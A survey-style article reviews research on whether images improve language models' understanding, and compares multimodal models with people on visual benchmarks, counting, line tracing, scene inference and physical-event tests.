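| Models | All questions | Visual | Non-visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 38.25 → 41.64 | 32.60 → 35.25 | 52.38 → 57.63 |
| Mistral-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 42.96 → 45.64 | 31.40 → 35.90 | 71.88 → 70.00 |
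| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.36 → 51.00 | 39.85 → 41.70 | 73.13 → 74.25 |
| Qwen2-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.32 → 63.89 | 52.75 → 54.45 | 86.25 → 87.50 |

The average gain was 2.32 points, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. With 1,400 questions, luck can easily move a score by a point or two. But all four models improved overall, and they improved more on the visual questions (2.7 points on average) than on the others (1.4), as you would expect from a small but real benefit. Making the model bigger helped far more, with Qwen2-72B scoring 13 points above Qwen2-7B without seeing any pictures.

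The results also depend on which text-only model is used for comparison. Qwen2-VL-7B was trained to follow instructions, unlike the plain Qwen2-7B. Compared with the version of Qwen2-7B that was also trained this way, it scored 5.9 points higher on the visual questions and 3.6 points lower on the others. Comparing these pairs therefore can't precisely measure how much images add.

Yang and colleagues also tested 349 sets of sensory adjectives to see whether models represented a word as closer to its synonym than to its antonym. BERT, trained on text alone, scored highest overall at 72.21 per cent, while a version of BERT trained with images scored 64.18 per cent. However, CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with captions, scored highest on visual words, at 75.37 per cent. One weakness of the test is that models often represented words as similar when they were only spelled alike,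 such as "sugarless" and "sugary". Still, CLIP's result suggests that pictures can improve a model's representation of visual words when training directly links pictures to words.

When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of the PerceptualQA questions, its score on the rest rose from 58.21 to 79.29 per cent. It still averaged about 67 per cent on questions about symbols, bodies and geometry, compared with about 91 per cent for people. Similar training didn't significantly improve the Qwen2 models.

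### Learning from scratch

The models in these pairs were trained on an enormous amount of text before they were given any pictures, so there may have been little left for pictures to add. Researchers have also trained models on much less text. In the BabyLM competition, they train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might encounter. The 2024 competition included a track that supplied pictures with half of the words, but no entry in that track beat the organisers' own baseline models.

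Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas (2024) found that pictures helped models learn the meanings of words, but almost only when the models had little text to learn from. Adding richer text sometimes cancelled the benefit. They also found that models relying mainly on pictures learned different things from those relying mainly on text. They concluded that current methods failed to make good use of the pictures.

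Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period. The network learned to match video frames with the words that adults were saying at the time. In a test, it chose which of four pictures showed a named object, such as a ball, and was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

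The network could not have learned this from text, because the task is to recognise the thing a word refers to. This is the kind of grounding Harnad wanted, and the network achieved some of it from very little data and without a body. But its training data depended on adults choosing the words and the child deciding where to look. Vong and colleagues also didn't test whether seeing the objects improved any ability other than recognising them.

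At a much larger scale, Junlin Han and colleagues (2025) varied the text that language models learned from before receiving any images. Training on computer code, mathematics and academic writing most improved the models' later ability to reason about pictures. Descriptions of the visible world also helped, but their benefit levelled off quickly. Recognising what was in a picture depended more on the image encoder and the later visual training. Mustafa Shukor and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models with different designs and mixtures of data, and found that starting with a ready-made image encoder had no inherent advantage over training one network on text and images from the beginning. Both studies help engineers build models that handle pictures well, but they don't establish how much pictures improve understanding that a model could show in words.

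### Do text and pictures lead to the same place?

The choice between training a model on text and training it on images matters much less if both lead to the same internal representation of the world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow and improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the reasoning is that a photograph of a horse and a sentence about the horse are both projections of the same reality, so two networks that each model their own data well enough should both approximate that reality.

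Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For a picture of an old red car, for example, an image model finds the 10 most similar pictures, and a language model finds the 10 captions most similar to the car's caption. If three of those captions belong to pictures the image model found, the car's score is 0.3. The average score over all 1,024 items measures the two models' agreement. They found that better language models had higher agreement with image models.

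The agreement was never high, though. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one image model and one language model in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score was 0.135, meaning that the models shared on average between one and two of their 10 nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the agreement was above chance.

Koepke and colleagues then increased the number of items to 15 million, and the score fell to 0.008. With only 1,024 items, both models may match the red car with the same other car because nothing is closer. With millions of items, the image model finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the models disagree even though both matches are good. Pairs of models of the same modality didn't lose agreement in this way, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain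 the drop.

The score of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would produce with 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues accept that the models share broad categories such as cars and birds, and the agreement persists if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. They argue that two identical representations would also agree on fine details. They also found that the improvement in agreement with better language models levelled off among recent ones.

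Defenders of the hypothesis could argue that the captions leave out too much. If a caption doesn't mention the angle of the car, no language model can group cars by angle, however well it understands cars. Koepke and colleagues tried richer captions and still didn't find detailed agreement. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because even a long caption omits most of what a photograph shows.

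Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures compare the overall arrangement of all the items, and their scores for two unrelated models increase as the models' lists of numbers get longer. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each allow 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances to get a high score by chance.

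Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeats the entire analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. A score counts as agreement only if it is higher than nearly all the scores from shuffled captions. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. Agreement remained on which items are near one another, but not on how near they are.

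Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local relationships. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of 1,024 items, an item's 10 nearest neighbours aren't very local and mostly reflect broad categories. On that reading, both studies found that models trained on text and models trained on pictures group items into roughly the same broad categories, but are much less alike in how they arrange items within a category.

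An average also hides differences between individual images. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measured how much vision models agree with one another about each image, and showed that selecting images by this agreement changes how closely vision and language models align. The result of a convergence test therefore depends partly on which images the researchers choose.

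*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If a state inside a model occurs with both horses and distant cows, a correlation can't determine whether the state represents horses or horses-or-distant-cows. Two models could therefore have matching patterns without representing the same things. The paper suggests looking at how a model uses its representations in a task.

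That would also be more useful for deciding what human-level machine intelligence needs. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks behave alike despite different internal representations, and other work in which text-only models solve problems that researchers had considered visual. A text-only model might organise its knowledge of cars differently from an image model and still answer every question about them correctly.

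### Little to add, or badly used?

When pictures barely improve a model's answers, the pictures may contain little useful information that the text lacks, or the training may make poor use of them. Only the first explanation would count against the claim that human-level intelligence requires the breadth of human senses.

Yang and colleagues favour the second reason. They point out that developers usually train models on still images with captions, which describe surface appearance but include little about how things feel or move. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, likewise argue that language dominates the adjustments made during joint training, so the visual part of the model adapts too little. The small-scale results by Zhuang and colleagues are consistent with both reasons, since richer text sometimes replaced what the models had learned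 from pictures, but the models also seemed to make poor use of the pictures.

To test whether pictures lack useful information or visual training fails to use it, researchers could describe each picture in detail, including the position, size and angle of every object, and train a text-only model on the descriptions. If the descriptions improved the model's answers and the pictures didn't, the information was useful and the visual training failed to use it. If neither helped, the information probably had little to add for those questions. Researchers should also train another model on the same pictures with the wrong captions, to check that any gain comes from what the pictures show and not just from additional training.

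Finding where the information gets lost would also help. A probe could test whether the image encoder's output contains the direction a bicycle is facing. If it doesn't, the encoder is losing the information. If it does, but the complete model can't identify the direction, the language model isn't using the information it receives. Tests with pictures can examine this second failure directly.

Researchers could also keep the images and change the training task, for instance by having the model predict what happens next in a video instead of matching images with captions. A large improvement from any one method would show that vision has something to add, even if other methods had failed. The case that vision adds little therefore requires failures with many different methods, because each failure is evidence only against the method tried.

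The experiment should also vary the amount of text, as in the video experiment that would test LeCun's claim, to see whether pictures keep their advantage as the text grows. The questions would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, unlike many of PerceptualQA's questions about taste and smell. Running the experiment at the scale of the strongest models would require training one without pictures, which their developers have little commercial reason to do.

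## Tests of machine vision against human vision

Current systems read printed text about as accurately as people do, but they miscount objects and lose track of lines in puzzles meant for children. The claim that they perceive poorly therefore fits some visual tasks much better than others.

### A broad comparison

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and sorted the results into 34 capabilities. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the month of the study, had the best score on 32 of the 34. The paper gives a human score for 16 capabilities, and the best system beat people on five of them. The table shows the scores for ten of the 16, in per cent.

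| Capability | Best system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
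| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that the systems are better at interpreting what a picture shows than at measuring or reproducing it. In microscope images, for instance, the systems could find cell nuclei but struggled to tell one type from another. When they rebuilt a scene in three dimensions, even the best system had about 2.3 times the error of a program designed for that one task. When Astra and a companion image generator brightened a dark photograph of a bowling alley, they also turned four pins into five and changed the lettering on a banner.

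Some of these failures have little to do with human-level vision. Most people couldn't classify cell nuclei either, so the human score of 82.0 presumably comes from trained people. Nobody can restore a dark photograph by eye. The gaps in recognition and counting are more serious, because nearly everyone can do both.

### Puzzles for children

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the simplest visual tasks that models get wrong. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then wrote 388 questions that need very little language or knowledge. A typical question involves matching an object to its shadow, finding two identical figures, or counting the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model they tested in January 2026, scored 49.7 per cent,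 followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 per cent. No model got more than 20.5 per cent of the block-counting questions right, while the adults got all of them right.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school. Gemini did better than the average three-year-old but worse than the average six-year-old, by about 20 percentage points, or four questions. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

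The same models did very well on university-level questions, even though they acquired basic vision later or not at all. Children develop basic vision before they learn to talk or go to school, and many people assume that the later abilities depend on it. The models' results are evidence against the causal form of the requirement claim, at least for the abilities that such exams measure.

In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using 500 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading clocks and fitting jigsaw pieces. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 67.33 per cent. GPT-5 scored lowest on visual tracking, such as following a path, at 48.00 per cent.

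*ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested four newer models on BabyVision. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 55.07 per cent in ordinary use and 80.76 per cent after a change in how it received the pictures. The best score in the BabyVision paper was 44 points below adults, and the best in *ResVision*, ten months later, was 13 points below.

### Following a line, step by step

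In one BabyVision question, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The cup's line ends at the blue bin, the newspaper's at the yellow one and the apple core's at the green one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The cup's line runs left, down the outer edge of the picture, along the bottom and up to the green bin.
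2. The apple core's line runs left along the top, then down into the blue bin.
3. One line remains, so the newspaper goes to the yellow bin.

The model swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model switching from one line to another where they cross. A person's eye tends to carry straight on through a crossing, because a line rarely turns sharply there. The model instead described the route in words, and a phrase such as "curves down" can fit both lines leaving a crossing. The model chose the correct bin for the newspaper by elimination, so this isn't evidence that it can trace a line.

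Even a low error rate at each crossing would add up quickly. A model that chose the right branch 90 per cent of the time would get through eight crossings without a mistake only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). If this explanation is right, models should usually get the first few crossings right and go wrong later.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a harder test with 17 tasks of five questions each. A program draws the exact shapes, and an image generator then turns them into a realistic scene, such as a tangled rope lying on driftwood. Three of the tasks require listing, in order, what a line passes through or crosses. Across 18 runs with different models and settings, no model got a single complete list right. Most lists were wrong by the first or second entry, so the models may never have been following the line, rather than losing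 it partway.

The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.5, answered 9 of the 85 questions correctly, or 10.6 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got three right. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent and took about half a minute per question. The more objects there were to count, the larger the share the models missed. When asked to find differences between two panels, models in some runs answered "none" nearly every time.

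Zhang and colleagues also ran a blind control, in which GPT-5.5 received the questions without the images and answered two correctly. It also answered two correctly with the images but no time to reason, so the images didn't improve its score under that setting. Raising its reasoning to the maximum increased the cost per question nearly a hundredfold and added seven correct answers.

Models did much better when they could write and run their own image-processing programs. With these programs, Claude Fable 5 scored 50.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 37.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.7. Each question took 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63. Code worked best for comparing shapes, which a program can measure, and worst for tracing. It also led to errors that a person would have caught at a glance. In one maze, a program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor. The model checked the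 route drawn over the picture, reported that it never crossed a hedge, and gave the wrong answer.

### Easy questions that models still miss

All the models in the ActiveVision study are older than GPT-6 Astra, and line tracing seems to have improved a great deal since. The evidence comes from *HumanSightBench*, for which Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 short questions about images. They kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly and nobody could answer it from the text alone. They then removed questions that models already answered easily. A model gets credit if any of its three attempts is right.

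Astra had the best overall score, 65.6 per cent, just ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max at 63.9. On line tracing, Astra scored 84.0 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 28.0. Every model's line-tracing score is a multiple of 4 per cent, so there were probably only 25 such questions. Even so, a difference of 14 questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

Counting remained poor. Astra again scored highest, with just 27.5 per cent. In one picture, 106 rings are exactly the same colour as a marked ring. Four leading models tried to count them three times each, and their answers ranged from 16 to 171. They described going through the picture region by region and giving coordinates, but their totals changed from one attempt to the next, so the coordinates can't have been reliable.

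### Video

Models score highly on one well-known video test, though video would seem harder because a model has to follow objects over time. The Perception Test has multiple-choice questions about short videos, many of them showing people handling objects on a table. *Perception Test 2026* (Kitashov, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 91.4 per cent, up from 81.2 in 2025. Guessing would give about 31 per cent. When researchers introduced the test in 2023, they put human accuracy at 91.4 per cent and the best model's at 46.2. The 2026 winner scored 92.2 per cent on the original questions, so it did about as well as people.

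The winning team combined three models that individually scored between 78 and 83 per cent. The runner-up scored 91.0 per cent with one model, which it instructed to write down the evidence in the video before comparing the answers. Most of the hardest remaining questions involve physics, such as what would have happened if an object had been moving faster.

Longer videos are harder for a model working alone. KilometerVision, a newer part of the competition, uses videos of city walks that last up to ten minutes. A question might require choosing the map that shows the walker's route. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 60.4 per cent without special tools. A system that could use programs for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, with no limit on computing, scored 90.5 per cent. Its developers let it work out its strategy partly on a tenth of the test questions, without the answers, so its score may be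 slightly too high.

### Where the picture gets lost

A person tracing a rope keeps looking back at it, but most multimodal models convert the image into tokens once, as in the street photograph described earlier, and then reason from those tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can still shift its attention among the tokens as it reasons. But it can't recover detail missing from them.

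In Zhan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3's BabyVision score rose only from 55.07 to 59.37 per cent when the model could crop and re-encode parts of the image. One reason may be that a crop leaves out the surroundings, making it harder to tell where the detail belongs. In a separate test on 50 BabyVision images, a model correctly placed an enlarged detail in the full scene 72 per cent of the time when given both together, but only 40 to 58 per cent when given the crop alone.

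Resizing the whole image before encoding it helped much more. This raised Kimi K3's score to 74.05 per cent, closing about half its gap with adults, and raised the score of Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, a smaller relative of Qwen 3.8 Max, from 47.16 to 70.88 per cent. Enlarging an image spreads the same information about the scene over more tokens, so each token has less to represent.

Zhan and colleagues measure how crowded a token is by the number of repetitions of a pattern that fall within it:

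repetitions per token = (pixels per token × repetitions per pixel) ÷ enlargement

If a token covers 32 pixels across and a pattern of stripes repeats every 16 pixels, each token represents two repetitions. Zhan and colleagues found that a simple formula could recover such patterns from Qwen's final image tokens only up to about 0.77 repetitions per token. Enlarging the image three times in each direction reduces the two repetitions per token to 0.67, which is below that limit, but takes nine times as many tokens. Their method therefore enlarges detailed images more than plain ones. Using many tokens for every image didn't work as well. Kimi K3's average score over five benchmarks fell from 78.72 per cent with 2,048 tokens to 73.58 per cent with 5,120.

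BabyVision is an unusually favourable case for this method. Across 29 benchmarks and four models, resizing raised scores by about 2 points on average, and Kimi K3 did slightly worse with it on CountQA, a counting test. Zhan and colleagues also used some BabyVision images to diagnose the problem, so BabyVision wasn't an entirely fresh test of the solution.

Counting seems to fail at a later stage, after the image has been encoded. Zhan and colleagues gave Qwen strips containing between 6 and 20 objects spread over ten tokens. A simple classifier trained on the image tokens identified the correct number every time. Qwen's language model, given the same tokens, was right at least 93 per cent of the time when there were fewer objects than the ten tokens, 27 per cent of the time when there were ten, and never when there were more. The encoder had therefore kept enough information to tell the numbers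 apart, but the language model failed to use it. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, which had been trained on similar strips and only had to choose among seven numbers, but a better camera or encoder still wouldn't have fixed this error.

Shapes are also hard to put into words. In another BabyVision question, Gemini had to choose the piece that fits a gap. It described one piece as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", and picked the wrong one. Chen and colleagues argue that models turn shapes into descriptions like these and lose the exact outline, whereas people compare the outlines directly. This explanation fits the models' better results on puzzles that a short verbal rule can solve, such as turning a pattern by a fixed amount.

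If words are the main obstacle, models should do better when they can draw their answers. Chen and colleagues had three image generators draw answers to 280 of the questions. The best scored 18.3 per cent overall, and none solved a single maze or connect-the-lines puzzle. This shows that drawing the answer isn't enough, but it doesn't refute that explanation, because image generators are different systems. Reasoning in words can help once a model has access to the detail. With the resizing and cropping methods in place, Kimi K3's score on BabyVision rose from 58.08 per cent at low reasoning effort to 80.76 at the maximum.

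Models also misread images when their language prior outweighs what the image shows. One picture in HumanSightBench has a speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". All four models in the example answered "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. Wang and colleagues report that models shown a five-legged cat often answer that it has four legs. Su and colleagues caution that their examples don't show how common such errors are.

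Some errors that seem to come from a model's expectations may begin with a poor view of the image. Zhan and colleagues also tested models on VLMsAreBiased, a set of pictures in which familiar things have been changed, such as a logo with an extra stripe. Resizing alone raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 62.17 to 75.00 per cent, and the full method raised it to 88.75. The model's expectations presumably hadn't changed, but it had better evidence against them. Kimi K3 improved less, from 46.17 to 60.50 per cent with the full method, so a clearer view doesn't always solve the problem.

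In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested how models weigh an image against text that contradicts it. An ideal observer weights each source in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error. Suppose a picture suggests six objects, with a typical error of one, and a caption suggests ten, with a typical error of two. The picture gets four times the caption's weight, and the best estimate is 6.8. If the picture becomes blurrier, the observer should rely more on the caption. Six models adjusted their weights in the right direction, but only 11 to 82 per cent as much as an ideal observer would. Many of their answers copied the text.

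Training may teach models to ignore information they don't need. Xie and Alanwar further trained a robot-control model on images that always contained a visual tag identifying the task. The model never learned to use the tag, because the written instruction already identified the task. Models can also ignore the text. Another model followed the instruction 97 per cent of the time when nothing else identified the task, but never when the layout of the scene identified it. If developers train a model on questions that it can mostly answer from text, the training does little to teach it to use images. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model scored 42.9 per cent on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, without the pictures.

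### Why the tests disagree

GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 per cent on counting in tests by Rasheed and colleagues but 27.5 per cent in tests by Su and colleagues, who allowed it three attempts. The main reason is probably that Su and colleagues removed questions that were easy for models. Suppose a model can answer 900 out of 1,000 counting questions. If researchers discard 850 of those 900, it gets 50 of the remaining 150 right, and its score drops from 90 to 33 per cent although its ability hasn't changed.

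A filtered test can reveal a model's weaknesses, but not how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary use. Rasheed and colleagues also favoured benchmarks that are still difficult for current systems, so their sample wasn't neutral. To estimate everyday performance, researchers would have to choose visual tasks that people commonly do, before seeing how any model performed.

Small samples make these scores uncertain. GPT-5.5 answered 9 of 85 questions correctly in ActiveVision, so its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 19 per cent. That range is far below the human score, but it is wide enough to make rankings among the models unreliable. Each task has only five questions, so a single answer changes a task's score by 20 points. Wang and colleagues claim that larger models don't see better, partly because one Qwen model scored 38.58 per cent and a larger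 one 36.27, but on 500 questions luck could easily produce that difference. Chen and colleagues found that larger Qwen models mostly did better, with scores rising from 13.1 per cent for the second smallest to 22.2 per cent for the largest.

Giving a model tools can change its score more than replacing it with a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went from 3.5 to 50.6 per cent on ActiveVision when it could write code. The higher score is a fair measure of what a system can accomplish, but not of how well the model itself sees. The tool-using systems also took about 25 times as long as people, which matters for controlling a robot or a car.

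The human scores are also limited as a baseline. The adults Chen and colleagues tested all had university degrees, and the human scores for ActiveVision and KidVis come from three people each. HumanSightBench has no independent human score, because Su and colleagues kept only questions that three people had answered correctly. Rasheed and colleagues report that the best system scores 86.0 per cent on medical questions with images and people score 45.5 per cent, but the comparison means little unless we know whether those people were doctors.

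The studies still agree that Astra counts worse than people, both on Rasheed and colleagues' broader selection and on Su and colleagues' filtered one. They also agree that it does better at questions about what a picture means than at questions that need exact measurement. BabyVision and ActiveVision show that earlier models were far behind people on simple tasks, but newer results on BabyVision and line tracing suggest that some of those gaps are closing fast.

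### Similar scores, different mistakes

A model can match people's accuracy and still see differently. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on filled-in silhouettes of objects and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier study. The models sorted each silhouette into one of 16 categories, such as animals and vehicles, from its outline alone. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people.

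Athreya and Malladi then measured whether each model made its mistakes on the same silhouettes as people did. Two observers who are both right 80 per cent of the time will agree about 68 per cent of the time by chance: 0.8 × 0.8 for both being right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for both being wrong. If they are actually right or wrong together 84 per cent of the time, they have covered half the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

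(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

People don't agree perfectly with one another either, so Athreya and Malladi used the average score between pairs of people as the standard. Only 4 of the 34 more accurate models reached it, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 typically scored about 78 per cent of it, so their mistakes overlapped with people's a good deal, but less than people's overlap with one another's. The test had only 80 silhouettes, and models that resembled people on this task didn't reliably do so on three others, which involved grouping colours and objects.

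Most definitions of human-level intelligence are based on results, so a machine can meet them even if its pattern of mistakes is unusual. But such a machine is harder to supervise, because people can't easily guess which pictures it will misread. It is also a poor substitute for a human viewer, for instance when a designer wants to know whether readers will find a chart confusing.

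## Tests of understanding scenes, physical events and people

Someone who sees a picture of a toddler at the top of a staircase expects a fall. The picture shows only a child and some stairs, so the viewer must infer the danger from what they already know. Most of the questions about cups, crossings and counted rings could be answered by looking carefully, but understanding a scene also involves working out what happened earlier, what will happen next and what the people in it want. Current models do much worse than people at this, although one has learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need.

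### Inferring what a picture leaves out

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 multimodal models on 522 questions about 288 images and 234 silent video clips, the longest 28 minutes. A question might be whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a man stopped running after a bus. Trained annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review cut them to 1,164, then 559, then 522. Reviewers rejected questions that zooming in would settle, which is the opposite of BabyVision's approach. They also rejected questions that needed specialist knowledge or whose answer they couldn't all agree on.

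Twenty people scored 93.1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the models, with 53.6 per cent at its highest reasoning effort. Most models scored below 40 per cent. The table gives the results in per cent for people and three of the models.

| Kind of inference | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later events, and causes | 97.0 | 58.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
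| Space and physical properties | 94.9 | 53.6 | 44.9 | 37.5 |
| What people think, want and expect | 89.1 | 46.1 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
| Patterns and consequences | 89.2 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 48.4 |
| All questions | 93.1 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 41.6 |

Social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models, which averaged 24.4 per cent on it and 34.1 per cent on the other three areas. But people also did worse on social questions than on questions about time or space. Relative to people, Astra did only slightly worse on the social questions, where it was 43 points behind, than on the spatial ones, where it was 41 behind.

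Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53 per cent to misperceiving something visible, such as which way a person faces, 41 per cent to a faulty inference about something the scene only implies, and 5 per cent to drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts. Even on questions about what someone believes or intends, only 23 per cent of the failures came from misreading a motive or feeling, while 39 per cent came from missing the decisive cue and 22 per cent from mistaking one person or object for another. In one 20-minute film, a man approaches a couple because the woman has dropped her handkerchief. Astra answered that he had noticed her looking at him through opera glasses, a plausible motive but one based on the wrong event.

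This breakdown is less reliable than the scores because Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. Astra's answers also averaged only 40 tokens, which is rarely enough to tell whether the model misperceived the scene or reasoned badly about it.

### Where the light bulb would land

One question is about a photograph of a bald man in red glasses with a light bulb hanging above him, and where the bulb would land relative to his body if it fell. It would land behind him. The top of his head shines, but the bulb doesn't light his face or cast a shadow under his chin, so it must hang behind him. Someone who judged only by the bulb's position in the flat picture, directly over his head, would say it would hit him.

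Claude Opus 5 got this right on all three attempts when it simply looked at the picture. It then tried again in Claude Code, a program that let it crop images and run its own software:

1. It enlarged the bulb, the head and the glasses.
2. It used the brightness of the pixels to find the exact centre of the bulb.
3. It drew a vertical line down the picture from that point and found that the line crossed the man's head.
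4. It noted that a bulb hanging half a metre behind him would miss, but dismissed this because it thought the light was hitting his forehead from the front.
5. It answered that the bulb would land on his head.

The measurement was accurate but of the wrong thing, because a vertical line on a photograph doesn't show depth. Astra made a similar mistake when it said the letter T on a shop sign would fall on a stop sign because the two lined up in the picture.

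Tools helped overall. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent, and a similar program from OpenAI raised Astra's from 54.4 to 59.3 per cent. Across the four combinations of model and program that Guo and colleagues tried, failures caused by missed cues fell from 154 to 110. Failures caused by mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space barely changed, from 102 to 101.

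### How much the score can bear

Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers by checking them against written reference answers. Judges from OpenAI and Google agreed with it on more than 95 per cent of the answers they re-graded, and ranked five models in the same order. This is good evidence that the grading was consistent, but it doesn't show that the reference answers are right, because all three judges used the same ones and none saw the pictures.

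Some reference answers are debatable. When asked who is paying least attention in a meeting, Astra chose a man looking at the camera, but the reference answer is a woman looking down, who might be taking notes. Guo and colleagues say that their social questions measure agreement with the annotators, who may come from a narrow range of backgrounds, rather than the truth about the people pictured. Still, people who answered in their own words matched the reference answers 93.1 per cent of the time, so bad questions can explain only a small part of a 40-point gap.

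Filtering for agreement inflates the human score, because the review would have removed any question about a scene that people interpret differently. Such scenes are common in everyday life, so people's accuracy on everyday inferences in general is presumably lower than the 93.1 per cent they scored on clear cases. The filter may also have lowered the models' scores, since it removed questions whose answers are plainly visible, which models tend to do best on. Unlike in HumanSightBench, though, a question could be included even if a model answered it correctly.

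In a blind control, Astra scored 6.6 per cent without the images and videos. But its instructions for that run were to say when it lacked information and not to guess. Many of the questions have only two plausible answers, so a model that guessed freely would have scored higher. The control shows that few questions can be answered from their text alone, but it understates how much lucky guesses could add to the ordinary scores.

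The video comparison with people was also not quite equal, because Astra received at most 500 still frames from each clip. Its video score rose from 33.8 per cent with 10 frames to 51.7 per cent with 500, though most of that gain came from the first 100. The frame limit can't explain the gap on still images, where Astra scored 55.6 per cent and people scored 94.1 per cent.

### Possible and impossible events

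Psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them something impossible, such as a box that stays up with nothing under it. Babies a few months old look longer at such events, as if surprised. Researchers have adapted this method, called violation of expectation, to machines.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos about four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that either has a brick in the way or doesn't, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on. Changing course is possible only with the brick there, and rolling straight on is possible only without it. A model therefore can't succeed by always judging one of the motions impossible.

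People judged 96.4 per cent of the videos correctly, while guessing would give 50. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the multimodal language models, scored 55.6 per cent in the best of several runs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Models that predict video took a different version of the test, which used their prediction error as a measure of surprise. The best of them, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 98.3 per cent on the original IntPhys, which used much simpler scenes, so success on those evidently didn't carry over to realistic ones.

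A later study, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), used probes trained to detect impossible events from models' internal representations. The models, which included V-JEPA 2 and several video generators, performed similarly, all scoring between about 55 and 68 per cent on the four principles in IntPhys 2.

### Whether a box falls

A video generator turns a picture and a description into a clip of what might happen next. Some developers promote these systems as simulators of the world. A clip can look realistic and still show the wrong outcome, so *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares clips made from pairs of nearly identical pictures. In one picture, a box extends over a table edge not quite far enough to fall, and in the other just far enough. A generator gets credit for a pair only if both clips show the correct outcome.

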